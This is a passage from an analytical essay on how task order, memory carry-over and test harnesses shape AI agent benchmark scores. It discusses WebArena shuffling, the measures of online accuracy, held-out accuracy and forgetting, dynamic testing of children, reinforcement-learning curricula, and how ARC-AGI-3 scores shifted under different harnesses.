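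Special memory software generally did no better than keeping the whole conversation. Sonnet 4.6 gained 18.2% with notes, less than it did with the whole conversation. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with the whole conversation, 7.8% with notes and 20.2% with Mem0, a system that extracts and retrieves memories. Keeping the whole conversation may have worked better here than in the million-token programming sessions because most of the sequences were shorter.

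Asawa and colleagues argue that stringing together ordinary benchmark tasks cannot test learning, since a strong model could do well on them without learning anything. Froger and colleagues reply, in effect, that sequences designed to reward memory cannot show whether a persistent session helps or hurts on ordinary work. Both points are right, and they affect how to interpret a gap near zero. Opus 4.6 clearly learned something about the codebases it worked on, because it needed about half as much output to reach nearly the same success rate. This did not show up in its gap because the score counted only solved problems. The same kind of learning would count as a gain in the database sequence, where the score is the effort saved.

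In some sequences, a fresh agent also lacks information that it could not work out however able it was. One task from Asawa and colleagues asks the agent to map radio transmitters from 90 successive scans, and some transmitters are silent for long periods. An agent that sees only the current scan cannot know about a transmitter that is silent at the time. The gain on this task therefore reflects both having a record of earlier scans and being able to use it well.

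This dependence is stronger still in *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Its 701 tasks are chains averaging about seven subtasks, each in its own session. An agent might buy a television in one session and a stand that fits it in another. The later instructions leave out details that the agent should remember, so running a later subtask in a fresh session would not be a fair comparison, and the benchmark has no sequential gap.

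No agent completed more than 12% of the shopping tasks, and success on group travel plans rounded to zero for every method. Agents also answered a smaller share of subtasks correctly as they moved deeper into a chain. He et al. attribute this to small errors that accumulate, but without a baseline in which agents start the later subtasks fresh, it is also possible that those subtasks are simply harder.

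The best form of memory depended on the task. In web research, where one subtask could fill more than 120,000 tokens, a small OpenAI model succeeded on 6% of tasks with its full history and on 28% when a keyword search retrieved relevant parts. No form of memory helped with travel planning. *Harness the Memory* (2026) found the same with another small model, which satisfied only 2.6% to 4.0% of the travel constraints whichever memory it used. Scores this close to zero cannot show which form of memory is better.

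### Four measures of a memory

Even a clear gain within a sequence does not establish what the agent has learned. *Is One Score Enough?* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates four quantities. In its experiments, the model stays fixed and only a written memory changes. Let Acc(*x*; *M*) be 1 if the agent solves task *x* with memory *M*, and 0 otherwise. The agent attempts task *x*ᵢ with memory *M*ᵢ, then updates the memory to *M*ᵢ₊₁.

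- **Online accuracy** is the average of Acc(*x*ᵢ; *M*ᵢ), the success rate as the agent works through the sequence.
- **Held-out accuracy** is the success rate on a separate set of tasks, using the final memory. These tasks never update the memory.
- **Backward transfer** after *t* updates is the average of Acc(*x*ᵢ; *M*ᵢ₊ₜ) − Acc(*x*ᵢ; *M*ᵢ). It is positive if later experience helps with earlier tasks.
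- **Forgetting** after *t* updates is the average difference between the best result on *x*ᵢ with any memory from *M*ᵢ to *M*ᵢ₊ₜ and the result with *M*ᵢ₊ₜ.

Suppose an agent fails level 2, would pass it after one memory update, and would fail it again after a second. Backward transfer over the two updates is 0, because the agent fails at both the start and the end. Forgetting is 1, because the agent loses the ability it gained from the first update.

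A curriculum-ordered run normally records only online accuracy, the agent's accuracy on the tasks in the sequence as it works through them, which can be misleading. On APIBench, a benchmark about calling software libraries, the model Qwen3-8B had an online accuracy of 64.5% without memory and 80.8% with a memory that organises past experience as a graph. On held-out tasks, it scored 67.8% without memory and 67.5% with it, so the 16-point gain within the sequence did not carry over to new tasks.

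Retries can also make an agent's memory seem more useful than it is. Another method stores lessons from past attempts, and one version of it allows several tries at each task. On APIBench, that version scored 82.0% online, compared with 70.6% for the version with a single try. Much of its advantage over an agent with no memory may therefore come from the extra tries.

To measure backward transfer and forgetting, an evaluator has to save copies of the memory and run old tasks again. Dong and colleagues found that later updates often helped with recent tasks, but that the benefit did not build up and forgetting generally grew over time. Even on a task that the memory had just absorbed, along with feedback, success often improved by less than 5 points. (The improvement can never exceed the original failure rate, so there was less room for it on easy benchmarks.)

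### Tests that teach people

Psychologists have long debated whether a test should let people learn. An ordinary reasoning test gives no feedback and shows what someone can already do. *Dynamic Testing* (Grigorenko and Sternberg, 1998) reviews tests in which the person learns during the test and the examiner scores that learning. In some versions, the examiner tests, teaches and tests again, then scores the improvement. In others, the examiner teaches during the test and scores how much help the person needs.

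Supporters say this reveals differences that an ordinary test misses. Two children may get the same score even though one would master a new idea after a single hint and the other would need a lot of support. An ordinary test may also underestimate children who have had fewer chances to learn.

*Differential Effects of Social and Digital Feedback Interventions* (Büchli, Beckmann and Troche, 2026) tested these claims with 279 Swiss schoolchildren and 16 puzzles about patterns of shapes. One group received no feedback. In two other groups, a child who made a mistake moved to similar practice puzzles, with help from a tablet in one group and a trained instructor in the other. The help grew from a prompt to try again to the full solution. The score depended on how many steps a child needed.

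The teaching raised scores on the ordinary version of the test two weeks later, by 0.36 standard deviations in the tablet group and 0.84 in the instructor group, compared with children who had received no feedback. But scores from the teaching test did not predict school grades any better than scores from the ordinary one.

The teaching test also had lower internal consistency, a measure of how well the answers to different questions agree (0.65, compared with 0.78 for the ordinary test). Some loss is expected because children's ability changes as they learn during the test. The test is designed to break local independence, the assumption behind the success curves described earlier. Even so, its scores were no less stable over time, as both tests had a correlation of 0.71 with the ordinary test two weeks later.

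Doubts about dynamic testing as a whole are older. Grigorenko and Sternberg concluded that it had great potential that researchers had not yet fully realised. Twenty years later, Elliott, Resing and Beckmann (2018), in *Dynamic assessment*, found that the evidence for it still came mainly from case studies, and that gains from laboratory training tended not to transfer to the classroom. *When, How, and If Intelligence Testing Matters for Academic Achievement* adds that feedback and teaching are hard to standardise. It finds some evidence that dynamic tests predict outcomes, but less evidence that using them benefits students.

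Tests are easier to standardise with agents than with children. An evaluator can give every agent identical feedback and run the same agent with and without earlier experience, while Büchli and colleagues needed separate groups of children. Reliability is still a problem, because all the tasks in one session share a single history.

### Contamination or part of the ability

On one view, carry-over contaminates a measure of ability, because whether an agent can do level 4 should not depend on what happened to be in a script from level 2. Carry-over can also raise a score for the wrong reasons. In a pilot run that Froger and colleagues excluded from their results, a faulty setup left the reference solutions in the hidden history of the code. Agents in continuous sessions found them during the early tasks and passed everything by the third. Agents in fresh sessions never did this, because each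 reset erased what they had found.

On the other view, managing the memory and files carried over from earlier tasks is part of an agent's ability. People already use coding agents and personal assistants in sessions that last across many tasks, and an agent that is misled by its own notes is worse at that work. A test that resets the agent before every task leaves out this difficulty, which remains in real use. The results with DeepSeek v4 Pro and the training experiment both support this view, since agents that perform similarly in fresh sessions can differ considerably in continuous ones.

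Froger and colleagues go further and call managing persistent state a capability of the model, because DeepSeek v4 Pro's scores fell on two kinds of task in two harnesses. But in their own results, the same model lost 6.1 points on the programming tasks with one context window and 15.1 with another, which suggests the weaker conclusion that the skill is a property of the model and its harness together.

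The disagreement mostly disappears once the evaluator says what the ceiling will be used for. If an agent passes a task in fresh sessions, a failure late in a long session is not evidence that the task is beyond its ability. The agent in the invented table passes level 4 in 60% of fresh sessions and 45% of continuous ones, so it loses a quarter of its successes when it carries its history forward. A user could recover them by clearing the session before level 4, unless level 4 needs something the agent learned at earlier levels.

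## Easy-to-hard order compared with shuffled order

Froger and colleagues used only one order for each continuous session. To measure the effect of order alone, an evaluator has to change the sequence while keeping the tasks and the carry-over the same.

The comparison also has to be run without a gate, because if a failure ends the run, order changes the score even for an agent that learns nothing. In the running example, the agent clears 3.02 levels on average when it goes from easy to hard and stops at its first failure. If the evaluator shuffles the levels before each run, the average falls to 1.86, because a hard level often comes early and ends the run. The average would be 0.88 if the levels went from hard to easy.

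### How early results affect later ones

Without a gate, task order affects results mainly through the agent's notes. Notes written after a success usually describe something that worked, while notes written after a failure contain a guess about what went wrong, which may be mistaken. An agent that starts with easy tasks therefore begins with mostly sound notes. One that starts with hard tasks may record many wrong lessons and fail later tasks because it applies them.

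In the running example, the agent passes level 2 in 90% of fresh sessions and level 5 in 30%. Suppose when it attempts both in one session, passing the first task raises its pass rate on the second by 10 percentage points, and failing the first lowers it by 10.

| Order | First task | Second task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, then hard | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Hard, then easy | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
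| Fresh sessions | – | – | 0.60 |

The agent takes notes the same way in both orders, but its memory raises its score by four points in one order and lowers it by two in the other.

### The same web tasks in three orders

Ye, Li and colleagues at Salesforce AI Research tested this on agents that use websites in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (August 2026). They compared two methods that let an agent keep written notes between tasks. Neither changes the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Agent Workflow Memory writes a short procedure after each successful task and shows the agent all of its stored procedures on later tasks. ReasoningBank writes up to three general lessons after each task, whether the agent passed or failed, and retrieves only those that look relevant.

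The main experiments ran GPT-5-mini on three benchmarks, with three runs of each setting. WebArena has 812 tasks on sites such as an online shop and the code-hosting service GitLab. VisualWebArena has 910 tasks that require the agent to understand images, and SCUBA has 267 tasks in software for managing customers. After each task, the memory-writing model received the agent's true pass-or-fail result. This was better feedback than in earlier studies, which relied on another model's judgement.

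WebArena's default order follows the task numbers and runs roughly from easy to hard. The success rate of an agent without memory, averaged over 30 neighbouring tasks, starts near 75% and later falls below 40%. Ye and colleagues, who suggest that the task writers began with simple tasks, also ran WebArena and VisualWebArena in two shuffled orders. The table gives success rates in percent. Order makes no difference to the overall success rate of the agent without memory.

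| Memory | WebArena, default | WebArena, shuffled | VisualWebArena, default | VisualWebArena, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 54.8 | 54.9 | 54.9 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 54.1 | 49.1 and 49.8 | 54.5 | 52.4 and 52.9 |
| ReasoningBank | 56.3 | 49.8 and 50.7 | 55.6 | 56.0 and 56.4 |

On WebArena, ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points over the agent without memory in the default order and lost about 4.5 in the shuffled orders. The evidence for the gain is weak. Its p-value is 0.23, so a difference at least this large would appear in about 23% of such experiments if the memory had no effect. Three more runs of each condition lowered the p-value to 0.07. The loss is three times as large, and Agent Workflow Memory shows a similar one. The evidence that memory can do harm in a shuffled order is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helps in an easy-to-hard order.

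GitLab and the shopping site account for more than four fifths of the overall drop in ReasoningBank's success between the default and shuffled orders. Success fell from 59.3% to about 46% on GitLab and from 52.8% to about 43% on the shopping site. On map tasks, success was lower with ReasoningBank's notes than without memory even in the default order, at 48.6% compared with 53.2%.

Shuffling did not hurt ReasoningBank on VisualWebArena. It did lower scores on WebArena with two other models, though the effect was smaller. GPT-OSS-120B scored 40.6% without memory, 40.5% with ReasoningBank in the default order, and 37.0% with ReasoningBank in a shuffled order. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49.0%, 51.0% and 48.0% under the same conditions. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may write better notes.

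Shuffling also changes more than the order of difficulty. If the default order puts similar tasks next to each other, shuffling separates them, and the agent may lose the benefit of a recent, closely related note. A hard-to-easy order would help distinguish these effects, because it would reverse the difficulty but keep neighbouring tasks together.

### What the wrong lessons looked like

Ye and colleagues read a sample of ReasoningBank's notes and found that many were plausible but useless. They attribute this to underspecification, where the model writing the notes had too little information about the task or the environment.

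For example, the agents could only use a browser, but nobody had told the memory-writing model this. It often recommended solving tasks through an API, an interface for programs, which the agents couldn't use. It also advised them to ask the user for confirmation, but no user was there to answer, so an agent that followed this advice could wait until its time ran out.

One task asked the agent to show the user something that could relieve jaw bruxism (teeth grinding). The expected answer was a mouth guard on the shopping site, but the agent failed because it gave general medical advice without opening the site. It stored the lesson that it should gather details about the patient before giving medical guidance, which doesn't help with a shopping task.

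A faulty grader could have the same effect. One agent was asked how much the user had spent on a certain day and correctly answered $0.00. The grader marked this wrong because the expected answer was "0". The agent then stored advice to look for missing orders in the user's other accounts.

Agents can also learn bad methods from tasks they get right. One agent had to say whether a drive took less than an hour. When a map site failed to load the route, the agent estimated the driving time from the straight-line distance. Its answer of "yes" happened to be right, and it saved the method to memory as a reliable fallback. The earlier an agent saved this method, the more often it reused it on later tasks.

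To test their diagnosis, Ye and colleagues gave the memory-writing model three kinds of extra information: the grading criteria with the results, error messages from the website, and instructions that ruled out APIs and requests for confirmation. The agent did not see the grading criteria while it worked. With all three, ReasoningBank's score rose from 49.8% to 52.7% in one shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the other. This recovered 31% of the loss, but both scores stayed below the 54.8% that the agent scored without memory.

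Poor information thus explains part of the problem. Wrong lessons from failures cannot explain all of the rest, because Agent Workflow Memory records notes only on successes and still lost about five points on WebArena when the tasks were shuffled.

Another possible cause is that notes distract the agent from tasks it can already do. In easy-to-hard order, the agent meets most of the easy tasks while its memory is nearly empty, so few notes can distract it. In shuffled order, many easy tasks come late, when the memory is full. The agent would then score higher in easy-to-hard order even if it learned nothing useful from the easy tasks. An evaluator could test this by comparing how much shuffling lowers scores on easy and hard tasks, since this distraction should mostly affect the easy ones.

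### Differences between runs and between orders

Notes can also make results less repeatable, because early luck changes the memory, which affects every later task. Ye and colleagues compared the spread of results across three runs in the default order, with and without memory, for both methods on twelve groups of tasks. The spread was larger with memory in 17 of the 24 comparisons. On GitLab, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank.

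Three runs are too few to measure a spread well. When the team added three more, ReasoningBank's spread on the shopping site grew from 3.2 to 8.0 points. The effect of memory on the spread also depends on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, ReasoningBank increased the spread in only 5 of 12 comparisons. Even with that model, the spread on GitLab reached 9.4 points, so someone who ran the test only once could easily see a large benefit or a large loss where none exists.

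The figures above describe repeated runs of one order. In *Memory as a Controlled Process*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate variation due to task order from variation due to randomness in the model's output. Their system, MemCon, leaves the model unchanged and adds a small controller that learns when the agent should consult its memory. They ran it five times on ALFWorld, a benchmark of 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation, with a new task order and new random choices each time.

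They put the spread from task order at 1.8 and the spread from the model's randomness at 1.1. If these are standard deviations in percentage points and the two sources are independent, they combine to

√(1.8² + 1.1²) ≈ 2.1

This matches the overall spread in MemCon's reported score of 67.9 ± 2.1. Order would then account for about 73% of the variance. Five runs give only a rough estimate of that share, and *Memory as a Controlled Process* does not define its ± values.

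If the split is roughly right, repeating one order many times is a poor use of money. With *r* runs of a single order, the standard error of the estimated average across orders is

√(1.8² + 1.1²/*r*)

Nine runs of one order give a standard error of 1.84, while one run in each of three different orders gives 1.22. Repeating the same order reduces only the noise from the model, so the error from the choice of order remains no matter how many runs there are.

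This variation is also separate from the drop on WebArena. Jiang and colleagues measured how much random orders differ from one another, while the WebArena experiment compared random orders with an easy-to-hard order. Averaging over many shuffled orders gives an evaluator a precise estimate of how the agent performs on shuffled tasks, but not of how it would perform on a ladder.

### Practice schedules for agents that rewrite their own software

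The WebArena scores come from the tasks the agent was learning on, so they do not show how well prepared it was at the end. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on new tasks after they finish practicing. These agents improve themselves by editing their prompts, notes and harness code, while the model's weights stay fixed.

The benchmark, published in November 2026, uses games with adjustable difficulty. In one experiment, an agent using a method called HyperAgents practised two of the games, Combat and Hero, under four schedules. The table gives the agent's scores on new medium and hard tasks, with its scores before practice in the first row. The scores are not percentages and can exceed 1.

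| Practice | Combat, medium | Combat, hard | Hero, medium | Hero, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.597 | 0.233 | 0.100 | 0.026 |
| One medium task throughout | 0.772 | 0.507 | 0.100 | 0.017 |
| Varied medium tasks | 1.433 | 1.314 | 0.085 | 0.082 |
| Increasing difficulty | 1.332 | 1.080 | 0.152 | 0.024 |
| Mixed difficulty | 1.388 | 1.195 | 0.145 | 0.037 |

Practising with increasing difficulty gave the best results only on the medium Hero tasks. On the hard tasks, where a curriculum should help most, varied practice at medium difficulty worked better in both games. After practising with increasing difficulty, the agent did no better on hard Hero tasks than it had before any practice.

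The mixed schedule is the closest comparison for judging the effect of order, since it also covers a range of difficulties. It beat the increasing schedule in three of the four columns. With only one score per schedule, small differences such as 0.145 versus 0.152 could easily be chance, so the experiment does not show that mixing is better. But it also does not support the idea that easy-to-hard practice generally prepares an agent best for hard tasks.

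This is consistent with the WebArena results. An easy-to-hard order can raise an agent's score during the sequence, for instance by keeping bad notes away from easy tasks, without leaving it with better notes at the end. Dong and colleagues' distinction between online and held-out accuracy applies here too.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether practice at one difficulty helps with harder versions of the same game. Any ladder that lets agents carry experience from one level to the next relies on this to some extent. Across three methods and six games, the agents scored higher on the harder tasks after practice in 14 of 18 cases and lower in the other four. The ranking of methods could also change with difficulty. In a farming game, HyperAgents scored 1.179 and another method, AHE, scored 1.080 on new tasks at the practice difficulty, but on harder tasks HyperAgents scored 0.942 and AHE 1.069.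 An agent's progress on lower levels is therefore an uncertain guide to how much its experience will help on higher ones.

### Training that changes the model's weights

The best-known arguments for curricula come from training, where experience changes the weights. In *MEAL*, Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks by reinforcement learning to play Overcooked, a game in which two agents prepare and deliver soup together. On easy kitchen layouts, one agent can often do the job alone. Hard layouts are larger and often split by walls, so the agents have to pass ingredients to each other across counters.

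Tomilin and colleagues trained one group of agents on five easy layouts, then five medium ones, then five hard ones. The comparison groups trained on layouts of a single difficulty, with the same amount of training on each layout. The researchers scored every group on its last five layouts, so the all-hard group had already trained on ten hard layouts before those five. A score of 1 means delivering as many soups as one agent could by working perfectly alone.

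On the hard layouts, the curriculum group scored 0.653 and the all-hard group 0.328. The 95% margins are wide, at 0.181 and 0.238, because they come from only five training runs. The curriculum made no clear difference on the medium layouts, where the scores were 0.668 with it and 0.693 without it.

The gain probably arises because reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from, and agents rarely succeed at first on hard layouts. They succeed more often on easy layouts, and skills they learn there, such as filling a pot, carry over. An agent that takes notes, by contrast, can write a lesson after every failure, but the lesson may be wrong.

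However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of order. The curriculum group saw easy and medium layouts that the all-hard group never saw, so variety alone might explain the gain. A third group given the same 15 layouts in shuffled order would show whether order mattered. It is also unclear how far the result applies to language-model agents that keep fixed weights during a test, since the kitchen agents started with no knowledge of the game.

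### Success from starting points that the curriculum chose

Adaptive curricula use an agent's results so far to decide what it practises next, which creates a problem for measuring its ability along the way.

In *Empirical Reset Pose Curriculum for Multi-Step Manipulation Task*, Wong (2026) trained simulated robot arms by reinforcement learning, which again changes weights. In one task, the arm has to reach a cabinet, move to the drawer handle and pull the drawer open. An ordinary attempt starts from a standard position. The curriculum identifies the stage currently limiting the robot and starts about 30% of attempts just before it, from a situation saved during one of the robot's earlier successes.

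Attempts from these chosen starts succeeded at a rate of 0.92, compared with 0.74 from the standard start. The robot was equally skilled in both cases, but the chosen starts were easier because it had less left to do and because the curriculum drew them only from attempts that had gone well up to that point.

A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. If a robot reaches a good position at the handle in 80% of full attempts, and then opens the drawer 92% of the time, it completes the whole task in 0.80 × 0.92, or about 74%, of attempts. The 92% measures only how often the robot finishes once the early stages have gone well. Pooling all attempts would not remove the bias. If 30% of them began from chosen starts, the combined rate would be about 80%, still above 74%. This example is simplified, because the real starts came from several stages and the score reflects how far the drawer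 opens.

The bias can also distort the curriculum. Wong normally used only attempts from standard starts to judge which stage was hardest. When Wong used all attempts, the final success rate averaged 0.60 over 16 training runs instead of 0.70, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). A plausible explanation is that a stage looks solved once the robot passes it from favourable positions, so the robot stops practising it too soon.

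Good results from saved positions can hide a failure to learn the whole task. By the end of some training runs, the robots very rarely succeeded from the standard position, although they had passed the individual stages from saved positions about as often as robots that learned the whole task. Wong suggests that they had learned narrow solutions that worked only from the saved positions.

The curriculum's benefit also varied between tasks. When the arm had to lift a cube, 14 of 16 training runs with the curriculum reached more than 15% success, compared with 7 of 16 without it. On the cabinet task, average success was almost the same with the curriculum (0.703) as without it (0.700), because a few very bad runs cancelled out gains in the others.

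The same bias would arise on an agent ladder if the evaluator started a run partway up, from files left by an earlier successful run. The pass rate from that point would not measure how often the agent gets there by itself. Adaptive choice of tasks can also make an agent look worse than it is. A staircase keeps choosing levels that the agent passes about half the time, so a strong agent and a weak one would both have a raw success rate near 50%. An evaluator who uses an adaptive curriculum should therefore base claims about ability on separate attempts that begin from the standard start and use tasks chosen in advance.

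## How the test software moved the ceiling on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 under two test harnesses. The harnesses differed mainly in what the model could keep from its earlier turns. The model's best score was 62.7% under one and 99.9% under the other. The games, the order of their levels and the scoring were the same, so the runs show how much an agent's ceiling can depend on what it can keep between turns.

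### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. On each turn, the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and chooses one action, such as pressing one of five keys, undoing the last move or clicking on a cell. Nobody tells it what the actions do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nothing moves between turns, so fast reactions don't help.

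In each game, an agent must complete one level to reach the next. The first level is a tutorial, easy enough that random play sometimes completes it, with a 1 in 355 chance in the game ls20. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones, and *ARC-AGI-3* advises against simply making one rule bigger or harder. An agent that gets stuck in one game still plays the others, and each game has its own score.

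Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they played it. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people have finished each game, not that a typical person finishes them all. OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

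The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private games for a yearly competition. Scores from different sets are not comparable, and ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of whether the public or semi-private games are harder. *ARC-AGI-3* and ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* both describe the public games as easier, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder.

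### How the score works

For each level the agent clears, the score compares its number of actions, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*:

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Reasoning and tool calls do not count as actions. The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. For late levels, that may be very few people, since only those who cleared the earlier levels reached them.

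Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, which for a game with five levels gives

game score = (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + 3·S₃ + 4·S₄ + 5·S₅) / 15

where S is the level score, or zero if the agent did not clear the level. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

An evaluator can't tell from the score alone which level an agent stopped at. Suppose one agent clears four of five levels, taking twice as many actions as the baseline on each. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) × 0.25 / 15, or 16.7%. Another agent clears only three levels but matches the baseline on each, so it scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40%, more than twice as much. Even if the first agent cleared all five levels at the same pace, it would score only 25%.

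Two caps limit the reward for playing faster than people. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels cleared, so an agent that clears the first four of five levels gets at most 10/15, or 66.7%. *ARC-AGI-3* and ARC Prize's current documentation both state this rule. The second cap applies to each level, and the sources describe it inconsistently. The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* limits the ratio *h*/*a* to 1.15 before squaring it, which allows a level score of up to 1.32. The paper's explanatory text and the documentation limit the level score itself to 1.15.

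The difference matters when an agent is fast on some levels and slow on others. If it clears levels 1 to 4 in half as many actions as the human baseline and level 5 in twice as many, it scores 96.5% under the formula and 85% under the documentation. The scores in the two earlier examples stay the same because neither agent beats the baseline.

To save money, ARC Prize also stops an agent that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible, since a level cleared at that pace would earn only 4%. This is true of the level itself, but the cut-off also keeps the agent from reaching any later level. Suppose an agent would need six times the human number of actions to grasp the rules on level 2 but would match the human baseline on all the other levels. It would score 87% without the cut-off and 6.7% with it. This is an extreme case,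 but the cut-off would underrate agents that learn slowly and then play well.

### From below 1% to 7.8%

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, no frontier model reached 1% on the semi-private games. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. ARC Prize deliberately kept the test harness simple, giving the models no tools and telling them that their goal was to win and that their whole reply would carry over to the next turn.

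GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games in July. Two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the same leaderboard. Sol's result puzzled OpenAI's researchers, because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished Pokémon FireRed. They read some of its attempts and found two features of the test software that could explain its confusion.

First, after every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, which is the text a model writes for itself before it replies. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. Second, once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages.

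A grid has 4,096 cells, so if each action adds one full grid to the conversation, a window of that size holds only about 42 grids. A person needs about 50 actions for the sixth level of vc33, one of the public games. An agent that took as many actions would lose its first moves on that level from the window before it finished, along with everything it had seen on the five levels before.

OpenAI ran the public games again with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation. The other, compaction, summarises old material instead of dropping it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. It spent less time reasoning before each action when its earlier reasoning was available.

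OpenAI published only the combined effect of the two settings, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The company also stood to benefit from a better score. Still, the comparison used the same model and games, and ARC Prize later found a large effect of the same kind in its own tests.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* placed Sol's 38.3%, from the public games, above Opus 5's 30.2%, from ARC Prize's official leaderboard. Because the scores come from different sets of games, they do not show which model was better. The only sound comparison for judging OpenAI's change is between 13.3% and 38.3%.

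### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

By September, ARC Prize had begun to run models under two conditions. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's own tools for managing memory, which for GPT-6 Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize published these results on the semi-private games for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before acting:

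| Reasoning effort | Standard | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

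ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the small differences among the Provider Adapter scores may be due to chance. The gap between the harnesses is too large and consistent to be chance. A larger budget can't explain it either, because the Provider Adapter run was cheaper at every effort level. All twelve runs exceeded the limit of $10,000 per run in ARC Prize's testing policy, and enforcing that limit could have created another apparent ceiling.

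Reasoning effort probably matters more under the Standard harness because a model that has lost its earlier thinking can partly compensate by working things out again. In the bottom row, where reasoning effort was set to none, the model should have had little private reasoning to retain, yet the Provider Adapter raised its score by 61.5 points. This suggests that much of the gain came from a fuller record of the game, which compaction kept to a manageable length. ARC Prize did not test the two features separately, so this remains a guess.

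The scores also don't show how far up the ladders Astra got under the Standard harness. ARC Prize observed that once a frontier model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. If it was similarly efficient under the Standard harness, it lost most of its points there on levels it never cleared. But an agent could score 62.7% by missing only the last level or so of every game, or by finishing many games and getting stuck early in others.

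OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the model's score as 99.9% and called the benchmark saturated. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, then compared 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. Under the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large gain and does not depend on the new software.

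*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports further scores that ARC Prize announced on 4 December 2026. The table lists them with the September scores for GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

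The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results* page, which does not label the harness. It can't be the Standard harness, because the model scored 81.2% with that one. The harness affects the ranking as well as the scores. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by almost 11 points under the Standard harness but trails it slightly under the Provider Adapter. With adapters, the four models score within 2.5 points of one another and close to the maximum.

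### How forgetting looks like a limit of reasoning

On a ladder where later levels require rules learned on earlier ones, an agent that forgets those rules will fail more often at higher levels, even if it reasons equally well throughout. Suppose there are five levels, and each adds one new rule and uses all the earlier ones. An agent has a 90% chance of working out any rule it does not know, and it always clears a level once it knows all the rules. If it remembers everything, it has one rule to work out on each level, but if it forgets everything between levels, it has one on level 1, two on level 2 and five on level 5.

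| Agent | Pass rate on levels 1 to 5, once reached | Clears the whole game | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers, at human efficiency | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 59% | 69% |
| Forgets, at human efficiency | 0.90, 0.81, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59 | 21% | 43% |
| Forgets, with twice the human actions from level 2 | 0.90, 0.81, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59 | 21% | 15% |

The agent works out a rule equally well in all three rows. The forgetful agent clears the whole game only if it succeeds at 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 separate discoveries, so its chance is 0.9¹⁵. Relearning the same rules also takes extra actions, which lower the score sharply because the scoring formula squares the ratio. An evaluator who saw only the falling pass rates and the 15% might conclude that the agent could not combine several rules at once.

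In its July test, Sol thus had to pass each level to reach the next, as in a curriculum-ordered run, but it forgot much of its earlier work, as it would if tested on each level alone. It still had fragments of its old moves, which an agent in a fresh session would not, but these may have been hard to interpret without the reasoning behind them.

A model can store what it learns in programs it can reuse, instead of in retained reasoning. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model write and run code. In the game tu93, a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze. It then added one with rules for combat, another that predicted where patrols would move, and a fourth that checked its predictions against what it saw.

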